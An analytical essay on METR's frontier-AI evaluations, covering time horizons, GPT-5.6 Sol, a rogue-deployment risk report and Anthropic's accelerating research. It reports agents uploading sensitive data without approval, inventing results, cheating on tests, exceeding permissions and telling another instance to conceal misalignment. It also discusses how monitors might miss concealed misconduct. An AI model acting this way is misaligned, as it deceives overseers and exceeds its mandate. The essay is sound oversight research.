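The trend is a reasonable starting point. On the enlarged suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes. If horizons double every seven months, a new OpenAI model a little over seven months later would have a horizon of about 8 hours. If they double every four months, it would be about 14 hours. Sol's lowest score falls between these two predictions. To reach 71 hours, the horizon would have had to double about every seven weeks since November. Someone who had never tested Sol would be right to consider that unlikely.

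But METR tests new models partly to find out whether one has departed from the trend. It measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and then compared the result with the trend, but for Sol it used the trend to help decide which measurement to believe. If a test can't distinguish a time horizon of 11 hours from one of 270, its result gives us no reason to change our opinion about that range, and to that extent METR assumed what the test should have shown.

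The trend was also less reliable than usual. Mythos Preview had just made a large jump, and METR later found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before that, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

The benchmark scores are better evidence, because they come from separate tests and could have contradicted the trend. Cheating on those tests would mostly have raised Sol's scores, so unremarkable scores would suggest limited ability, provided that the tests were hard enough and Sol was not sandbagging. However, METR got the scores from OpenAI and did not publish them with its conclusion, so outsiders can't judge how far below the maximum Sol scored, or whether OpenAI's results were easier to interpret than METR's own.

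The second premise can't rest on time horizons either, because METR had no upper limit for Mythos Preview, one of the best existing models. It has to rest on the experience of AI companies, which had been using models of roughly this strength internally while people still directed and checked the research. This is strong evidence against full automation, which a company would almost certainly notice, but weaker evidence against the tenfold speed-up in METR's threat model, which could occur while people were still involved.

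METR's conclusion was probably right, but much narrower than the one it drew in November 2025. The Sol evaluation includes no forecast and nothing specific about rogue replication.

### Is open misbehaviour reassuring?

METR concentrated on Sol's capabilities because it considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. Once the capability measurement had failed, Sol's behaviour mattered more, and it was worse than its predecessor's.

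OpenAI had tested Sol by taking real conversations with an earlier model and letting Sol respond instead. Transformer reports that in about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Examples included uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results. OpenAI attributed the behaviour to Sol being too eager to finish the task and reading instructions too permissively.

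METR observed cheating and concealment of misbehaviour, and called this "a reassuring sign about OpenAI’s ability to catch catastrophic misalignment". METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect these tendencies, it would probably also detect worse ones, such as systematic power-seeking or a model pretending to share its developers' aims. METR credited OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, monitoring its own internal use of the model and sharing the incidents it found.

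OpenAI's monitors caught real misconduct, and OpenAI told an outsider about it. A company that reported no incidents for a model like Sol would deserve less trust. But a list of detected incidents doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many others the monitors missed. Catching a model that cheats to finish a coding task is also weak evidence that the monitors would catch a model seeking power, which would have much more reason to plan for them.

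Some of the incidents were already closer to deliberate hiding, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR also saw substantial awareness of being tested in the model's reasoning. Transformer notes, however, that Apollo Research found Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's system card acknowledges that Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or may have recognised them without writing it down.

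METR added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. This is consistent with finding open misbehaviour reassuring if both claims are about how well the monitors detect misconduct, but then an evaluator can't conclude much from the number of incidents alone. The evaluator would need to find out why the number had changed, for example by planting misconduct to see whether the monitors caught it, or by examining what the developer had changed in training. METR said that this was impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

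### From inability to means, motive and opportunity

METR had already tried an assessment with more access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR examined the companies' use of AI as a whole and designed the assessment to be repeated regularly, whether or not a model was about to be released.

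METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Unlike rogue replication, a rogue deployment does not require the agents to acquire their own resources outside the company. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). The inability arguments of 2025 mainly concerned means.

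On means, METR found in its progress report for March to June that agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. These projects included rebuilding an existing program, finding security flaws and making code run faster. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

One of the benchmarks was MirrorCode, which METR built with the research group Epoch AI. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code, and current agents could complete tasks that would take a person weeks. In November 2025, METR had used a similar job, rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it, as an example of 20-hour work that agents would probably still fail at six months later. MirrorCode's tasks may be unusually well suited to AI, since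 an agent can keep comparing its program with the original. But they show that a single horizon gives little information when agents can do weeks of one kind of work and fail at much shorter work of another kind.

To assess motive, METR used public reports, incidents that the companies disclosed privately, and cheating in its own tests, which also makes measurements of means unreliable. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

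On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitoring their reasoning will probably work. The companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions, but it varied in quality and had weaknesses.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to hide a large one from an active company investigation, or to keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

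The conclusion is still partly an inability argument, because the agents' inability to outwit people who are looking for them limits the danger. The time horizon suite hardly tests this ability. METR used four of its own benchmarks and two from others, together with information from the companies, public evidence of real-world performance and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. It also gave weight to notable absences of evidence. The findings still use human working time, in days or weeks, to describe the work that agents can do, but the summary does not compare a time horizon with a threshold in hours.

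This evidence relates more directly to the danger, but METR loses the main advantage of a time horizon, which is a continuous scale that it can project forward. Eight varied challenges can show that agents are bad at stealth now, but not whether they will still be bad at it in six months. METR forecasts a substantial increase but gives no number that could be checked against later results.

METR said its deeper access had let it make a statement bounding the risk without the caveats its previous projects needed. The statement could do without those caveats partly because it covers a single month that had ended before METR published it, so it needs no assumption about future growth. METR still depended on the companies for important facts. For example, they told it that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which affects how far anyone can trust that reasoning.

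### What the companies could withhold

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas OpenAI could legally have vetoed METR's earlier conclusions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public version itself. One week before publication, it sent them a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

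The companies kept control in other ways. Any of them could leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says the companies removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise, but readers have to trust its judgement on that.

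Letting companies withdraw creates a selection problem, because a company that expected an embarrassing result could have left without the public knowing it had taken part. This makes a reassuring report about the companies that stayed weaker evidence about the industry. The effect on this report's conclusion was probably small, because the report covered four of the largest developers and was not entirely reassuring. The effect could be larger if METR repeats the exercise when the results are worse.

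METR also acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with the companies affected the design of the pilot and how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so a reader can't easily tell whether one of them was much more exposed than the others. METR stood by its conclusions but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

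The new terms did not apply when METR evaluated a single model, Sol. METR again worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to review and approve the findings before METR published them in June.

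## OpenAI's and Google's work records: whether test horizons overstate real ability

METR's 2025 safety conclusions relied on the assumption that agents do worse in real work than on tests. If they do, a measured horizon is a rough upper limit on real ability, and a safety claim can hold even if the measurement is quite inaccurate. METR had little evidence for this assumption: some failures outside the test suite, a few manual code reviews and its trial with open-source developers. OpenAI and Google supplied much more evidence in autumn 2026, when they published how often their agents succeed at research tasks inside the companies.

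There was already a general reason to expect tests to overstate agents' real ability. Any task that a computer can score can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models heavily on such tasks. Kwa pointed out in his note for METR that to avoid overestimating real ability at all, a scorable task would have to be more realistic than the exercises the companies build for training, and that is hard to achieve.

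### What OpenAI and Google recorded

OpenAI published its first record, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September. The record covers tasks that OpenAI staff gave to coding agents as part of their work. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded, and measured each task's length by the estimated time a person would need to do it. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

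Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's test agents get no such help, so those successes are not comparable with passes on METR's suite.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, gives the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

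The trend is harder to interpret because the researchers chose which tasks to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in the choice of tasks may explain part of the rise. If researchers learned not to delegate jobs that agents fail at, the rate would rise without any change in the agents. If they began delegating harder jobs of the same length, the rate would understate the improvement.

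Google DeepMind published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October. In the model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. It found that some parts of the work were becoming automated but people remained involved.

### Naam's 16 and nine minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from both companies' charts that test horizons are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

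Naam compares these figures with projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. On that basis, the projected horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times Naam's figure, and roughly six hours for Google, which is 41 times his figure.

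Naam's 16-minute figure is higher than the one from OpenAI's own data because he allowed for researchers giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and for errors in the agents' tools. He says the uncertainty in this adjustment does not change his overall conclusions much.

OpenAI's headline findings are success rates rather than horizons, but they allow a rough check. The table below applies METR's formula to OpenAI's two bands of task length, treating each band as a single length, its geometric midpoint (about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes).

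| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 51 min | about 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The October result matches Naam's, though partly by luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment and this one does not. The implied 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the success rate, because it extends a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be about 10. The 50% horizon would change by only a few minutes in either case. Naam's order of magnitude is therefore sound, but the difference between 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google may mean very little.

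The projections are the weaker half of Naam's comparison, because nobody had measured an 80% horizon of six or nine hours for these models. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. OpenAI's best models in October were probably stronger than Mythos Preview, so the gap for those models is probably somewhat larger than 12 times, but part of the factor of 33 comes from extrapolating the index.

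Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. In the table, the 80% horizon did rise by only about 30% in seven months. But the 50% horizon rose by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, which is well within the range of METR's trends. Judged by the 50% horizon, performance on real work inside OpenAI was improving about as fast as performance on benchmarks, apart from any effect of changes in which tasks were chosen.

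### Why the same agent gets two horizons

Much of the gap may come from the companies using insiders' times, whereas METR uses those of newcomers to a project. For a task inside OpenAI, a natural estimate is how long it would take an OpenAI researcher, who knows the code and has probably done something similar before. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. At those ratios, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 1 hour 20 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes, a range that includes Mythos Preview's measured 80% horizon.

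Naam acknowledges this difference, which he puts at up to tenfold, but replies that the gaps he found are much larger. He is right about the gap between his figures and the projections. But if his figures are compared with METR's actual measurement, the difference in human times could explain all of the gap for OpenAI and most of it for Google. This is a conjecture, because METR's ratio comes from a handful of software issues and OpenAI describes the length only as the time "a human" would take.

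An agent inside a company also lacks context that its human colleagues have. If a researcher asks for "the usual comparison", for example, a colleague will know which one they mean. METR's tasks are self-contained, so the agent starts with everything it needs. Lee observes that in an ordinary workplace, tasks connect to other tasks, goals change along the way, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the job well.

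Vague and impossible requests lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent must succeed at 89% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. Given the slope of Mythos Preview's curve, this cuts the 80% horizon by more than half but the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. If one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent's 80% horizon would be zero. Naam's adjustment accounts for this problem for OpenAI, but he gives no adjusted figure for Google.

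Differences in marking could push the result in either direction. Success is harder to achieve at work than on METR's tests, because METR's programs check a fixed set of requirements, while a researcher also cares whether the code is readable and whether the experiment answers the question. But OpenAI relied on a classifier, which may accept work that a researcher would reject. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably raised its success rates, because agents tend to do best where results are easy to check.

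The cause of the gap matters for safety. Agents are less capable than METR measured if the gap comes from poor judgement or unreliable work, but they are as capable as measured if it comes only from counting an insider's minutes instead of a newcomer's hours.

### Developers with AI tools

In METR's early 2025 trial, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each. People often cite the trial as proof that test results don't carry over to real work.

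The slowdown conflicts with METR's horizons less than it seems to. The tasks took people who knew the code about two hours on average. At 5 to 18 times as long, a newcomer would need 10 to 36 hours, while the best agents at the time had horizons of around one hour. Based on those horizons, we would have expected agents to fail at most of this work if left alone. The trial also measured how long a person and an AI tool take together, which a horizon does not measure. Kwa notes that converting a horizon into a speed-up would require recording how long people spend prompting the agent, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves.

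METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with some of the same developers and a larger group of new ones. In February 2026 it reported that AI had reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect. METR did not trust these estimates because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study was therefore most likely to miss the people and tasks that gained most from AI, and METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

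The 2025 slowdown is thus poor evidence about agents in late 2026. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an OpenAI survey would rather work with the company's latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. This is only a stated preference, and developers in METR's first trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. However, the survey asked researchers to choose between the model and a human colleague, which METR's developers were not asked to do.

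### Kind of work against length of work

In OpenAI's figures for October, doubling the length of a task lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points, from 46% to 35%. Success rates for monitoring a training run and for writing code for the systems that run models differ by 54 points. Some of that gap may exist because one kind of task is longer than the other, but length alone is a weak guide to what an agent can do at OpenAI.

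Horizons differ even more across wider fields. Those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, which Kwa attributes to weaknesses such as poor perception. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some collections of tasks, length may not predict success at all. OpenAI found no correlation between job price and models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours. Kwa still doesn't know why. If success doesn't depend on length, the fitted curve is flat and there is no meaningful horizon.

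This matters most for research judgement, which tests made up of short, checkable tasks barely measure. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an attempt to test it directly. The researchers gave frontier agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars of computing budget and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' two write-ups and rejected both.

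The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When their own automated reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of doing better experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

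Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, more time would not obviously fix failures like these. They support METR's view that AI R&D automation is harder than a long software task, without relying on any conversion into hours.

### Witkin's objections

Nathan Witkin goes further than Naam in *Against the METR graph*, an essay for Transformer. He argues that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon transform work or threaten people, because its tasks are contrived and its human completion times come from a small, biased sample.

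Witkin's criticism of the tasks draws largely on METR's own list of how they differ from real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended answers or value judgements, and the test environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it. No model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. But those were models from early 2025, and Kwa and colleagues found that success rates were rising about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. If that continues, models would reach a given success rate on messy tasks later than on tidy ones, rather than never.

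Witkin also suspects that models have seen many of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's suite apart from the very short tasks, have public solutions. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families METR used to METR's published risk ratings, and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks. METR's later test on private tasks alone partly answers this concern, because most models' horizons changed little. Claude Opus 4.6 was the main exception. But a private task can still resemble a problem with a published solution.

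Witkin's sharpest criticism concerns the contractors METR timed on its tasks. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. For the 97 HCAST tasks, it used 286 successful attempts, about three per task, often by the same people. It also paid the contractors by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly.

METR's bonuses reduced the incentive to work slowly for hourly pay. Success earned a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took, and the fastest person earned a further bonus at the full rate. On a task that took four hours on average, someone who took an extra hour on purpose earned one more hour's pay but risked losing a bonus of four hours' pay.

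Kwa's note, written for critics in general, includes a reply to concerns about sample size. He argues that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so noise in the human times, and even errors that grow with task length, would hardly change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues similarly argued that their forecast would still matter if every absolute value were off by a factor of ten. These arguments support the trend, but they don't support a safety claim about one model.

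METR could reply that its contractors don't need to represent all engineers. Kwa says the most important thing about the conventions was to keep them consistent, and a consistent scale can be useful even if its unit is unusual. An hour on METR's scale then means an hour of a METR contractor's time. But anyone who sets a danger threshold has to use the same unit, and METR never measured how long a horizon, in contractor-hours, an AI would need to automate research.

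### When an overestimate is safe

Most of the errors these critics describe, such as familiar answers, tidy tasks, slow contractors and lenient marking, make horizons too long, so agents look more capable than they are. That is a serious fault in a forecast of how soon AI will replace workers. In an inability argument, however, it adds to the safety margin, because an agent that looks too weak to be dangerous on a test that overstates its ability is probably even weaker in reality.

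However, METR had already used part of that extra margin. It judged a 20-hour horizon safe partly because it expected agents to do worse outside the tests. Dividing the horizon by 33 while keeping the threshold at 20 hours counts the same gap twice, so the threshold would have to change too. At a ratio between 5 and 18, 20 hours on METR's scale is about one to four hours of an insider's time, and it is far from obvious that an agent able to do half of such tasks inside an AI company would be harmless.

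Low reliability is also less reassuring than critics of the horizon graph tend to assume. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the graph covers only software, and that Mythos Preview's horizon would be well below the top of the suite if METR required 80% or 95%. These are good reasons to doubt that such a model can replace an engineer. But an AI company can run several agents and keep the best result. If an agent succeeds 35% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts will succeed 82% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice, because attempts tend to fail on the same tasks and someone still has to recognise the good result. It is largest where results are easy to check, as they are in much of AI research.

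The extra margin disappears if the test does not track the dangerous activity. A very low score at operating a computer by sight is weak evidence of whether an agent can speed up the training of its successors, and a high score on software tasks is weak evidence of whether it could hide from investigators. We cannot call either score an overestimate or an underestimate of the ability we care about, because the score and the ability need not rise and fall together. If Witkin is right that the benchmark measures almost nothing of substance, METR's reassuring conclusions lose their support, as do the alarming forecasts he set out to criticise.

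OpenAI's and Google's records make that extreme view hard to hold for AI research. Agents succeeded less often on longer real research tasks, and their success rate rose over the same months as benchmark scores. The records provide almost no evidence about rogue replication, because they come from cooperative settings, where researchers wanted the agents to succeed and stepped in when they went wrong.

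Even in AI research, an agent can help people more than its ability to work alone would suggest. People in OpenAI's survey said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or in a separate question 40% of its staff, to keep their coding agents for three months, although Naam estimates that those agents are reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam also reports METR's judgement that AI probably caused most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. That is well below the tenfold speed-up in METR's threat model, but it happened while people were still directing the work and correcting the agents' mistakes, and tests of agents working alone cannot measure how much agents help under those conditions.

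## Claude Opus 5.5 and the study of Anthropic: judging acceleration by other evidence

METR tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, three months after it had failed to get a robust horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. It now asked directly about research inside the company that built the model. METR (2026) set out to assess two claims:

- **Claim A:** Using Claude Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic.
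- **Claim B:** AI had already dramatically accelerated AI R&D at Anthropic while the company was developing the model.

Neither claim requires AI to do research on its own. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found inadequate support for its conclusion about automated R&D, partly because the report overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Anthropic had also cited a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was weak evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

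### Ten days with Opus 5.5

Testing Opus 5.5 provides evidence about claim A, although whether the claim is true also depends on how Anthropic's researchers would use the model. Claim B is about the months before Anthropic finished the model, so no test of the model could settle it.

METR had access to Opus 5.5 for 10 business days and tested it on five tasks. One was the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning with a set of rated arguments. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to check whether the model stayed below any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

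Anthropic made that determination itself. Its *System Card* (2026) rates the model's AI R&D capabilities as equal to or slightly above those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and as far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. Anthropic said its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development" and that findings from external testing were consistent with this.

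That consistency is weak evidence. Ten days of testing could reveal a model so capable that acceleration was almost inevitable, but it could not distinguish a company working 1.5 times as fast as before from one working twice as fast. According to the same system card, progress had already sped up by a factor of at least 1.5, as Mowshowitz notes on his blog thezvi. Anthropic's determination therefore depended on its internal measurements. It also depended on the wording, because an acceleration would not count if it was brief, had causes other than AI or was slightly less than twofold.

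METR did the work under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of the text that appeared in the system card. Anthropic could then review and edit the draft, but METR signed off on the final version, so Anthropic could not impose wording that METR rejected. Readers can't see what changed between the two versions, so they can't tell whether METR expressed more concern in its draft.

### The expenditure horizon

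METR had been looking for a measure of research ability that accounted for cost. A time horizon is calculated from passes and failures, which discards information when a task has a range of possible scores. The method also doesn't fully specify how much money, computing power or calendar time the agent and the person may use. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement.

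Let A(x) be the improvement an agent achieves by spending x dollars, and H(x) the improvement a person achieves with the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the value of x, above zero, at which

A(x) = H(x)

The agent is better value than the person below that budget but worse value above it. The budget covers wages, the cost of running the agent and the computing power for experiments.

The curves cross because agents tend to find some improvements quickly and then stall. METR compares this to picking apples when only some are within reach. If an agent beats a person at a budget of $1,000, running it again will not double the gain, because it has already found most of the improvements it can.

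METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the contest's training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. Two prolific contributors told METR how much effort their improvements took. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR also asked an AI model to judge the effort behind recent contributions, and got a roughly similar figure. METR settled on about $2,500 per 1% and called that estimate highly uncertain.

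METR then started six agents from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR remeasured their final programs. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many changes and keeps the fastest result will seem to make progress even if none of the changes helped. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

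If human work costs $2,500 per 1% gain, a person would gain about 1.3% by spending $3,300. If the agent's gains had levelled off at 1.3% and human work actually cost $5,000 per 1%, the expenditure horizon would double to $6,600, but the agent's gain would still be only 1.3%. METR therefore expects the size of the gain to be more stable than the dollar figure.

On either measure, the agents contributed little. The Decoder puts the total human effort on the contest at around $250,000, about 75 times the highest expenditure horizon. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to include but considered most of them minor adjustments. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

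An expenditure horizon has a natural danger level, so a safety argument based on it wouldn't require guessing how many hours of work correspond to danger, as one based on a time horizon would. If an agent's returns stayed above a person's at every budget, the curves would never cross and the horizon would have no finite value. METR notes that if this were true across all the work of frontier AI research, many definitions would count the result as automated AI R&D. But the measure would become unstable as an agent approached that level, when it would matter most, because the two curves would run close together over a wide range of budgets and a small improvement could move the crossing a long way.

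Newer models may also stall later. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a related contest to train the model in as few steps as possible. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps in 8.7 days, closing about 82% of the gap. It had closed about 41% after 24 hours, when it reached 3,010 steps, so about half of its progress came after the first day. No agent found a fundamentally new method, and the techniques that worked resembled published ones, so the result is less impressive than an equal gain would have been in METR's test, where the agents started close to the human record.

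METR's test also left out researchers working with AI, which is how AI companies mostly use their models. If people chose well when to use an agent, the two together should do better than either alone, but METR's 2025 trial had shown that people using AI can also do worse than people without it. METR thought a controlled experiment would be very informative but hard to organize. In METR's (2026) follow-up with open-source developers, some refused to work without AI, and time measurements were unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. At Anthropic, METR instead measured how fast the whole company's models were improving.

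### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae. METR had much deeper access than in a normal pre-deployment evaluation. According to the report, as quoted on thezvi, this access included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

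METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite benchmark score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

Based on all its evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

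The published estimates had been rising for weeks:

| Estimate of how much faster Anthropic's progress had become | Factor |
|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Later system card, for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's benchmark measurement, November 2026 | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November 2026 | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

METR said its 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three such models, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation. Outsiders therefore lacked the data that best distinguished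 a lasting acceleration from one exceptional model.

METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with different benchmarks, and without certain models. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that almost every version still showed progress at about twice the old rate. That makes a statistical accident unlikely, but it does not show that the index measures the right thing.

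The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when we compare its models with those of other companies instead of its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

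Other evidence suggests that the index understates the change. METR observed that AI's improvement on mathematics benchmarks had not sped up much, even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but said he was convinced.

### AI's share of the acceleration

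METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but considered this figure very uncertain. It reached the figure partly by ruling out other explanations. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted.

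The timing is only weak evidence for this conclusion. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude was becoming good enough to write code alone for hours. But METR thought that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025, so the acceleration might have begun then even without the improvement in Claude's coding. The stronger evidence is that the fast pace continued as AI took on more of the work.

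One Anthropic researcher credited promising discoveries to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". A person must choose the ideas and recognise the good results, but can try far more ideas with Claude's help. Anthropic staff told METR that AI accelerated research mainly through this kind of assistance. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

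In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's pace.

A twelvefold gain for individuals could in principle fit a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

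1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

This equals 2 when f is about 0.55. So if a little under half of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which to run next, still ran at its old speed, the company's pace would only double, even if the staff were right. It is also quite possible that the staff were wrong, as developers in METR's 2025 trial were when they thought AI was speeding them up.

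### Spending on larger training runs

The main rival explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic spent more on computing power. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that the jump with Mythos might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't sustain. He thought it was too early to tell, since Mythos was a single data point.

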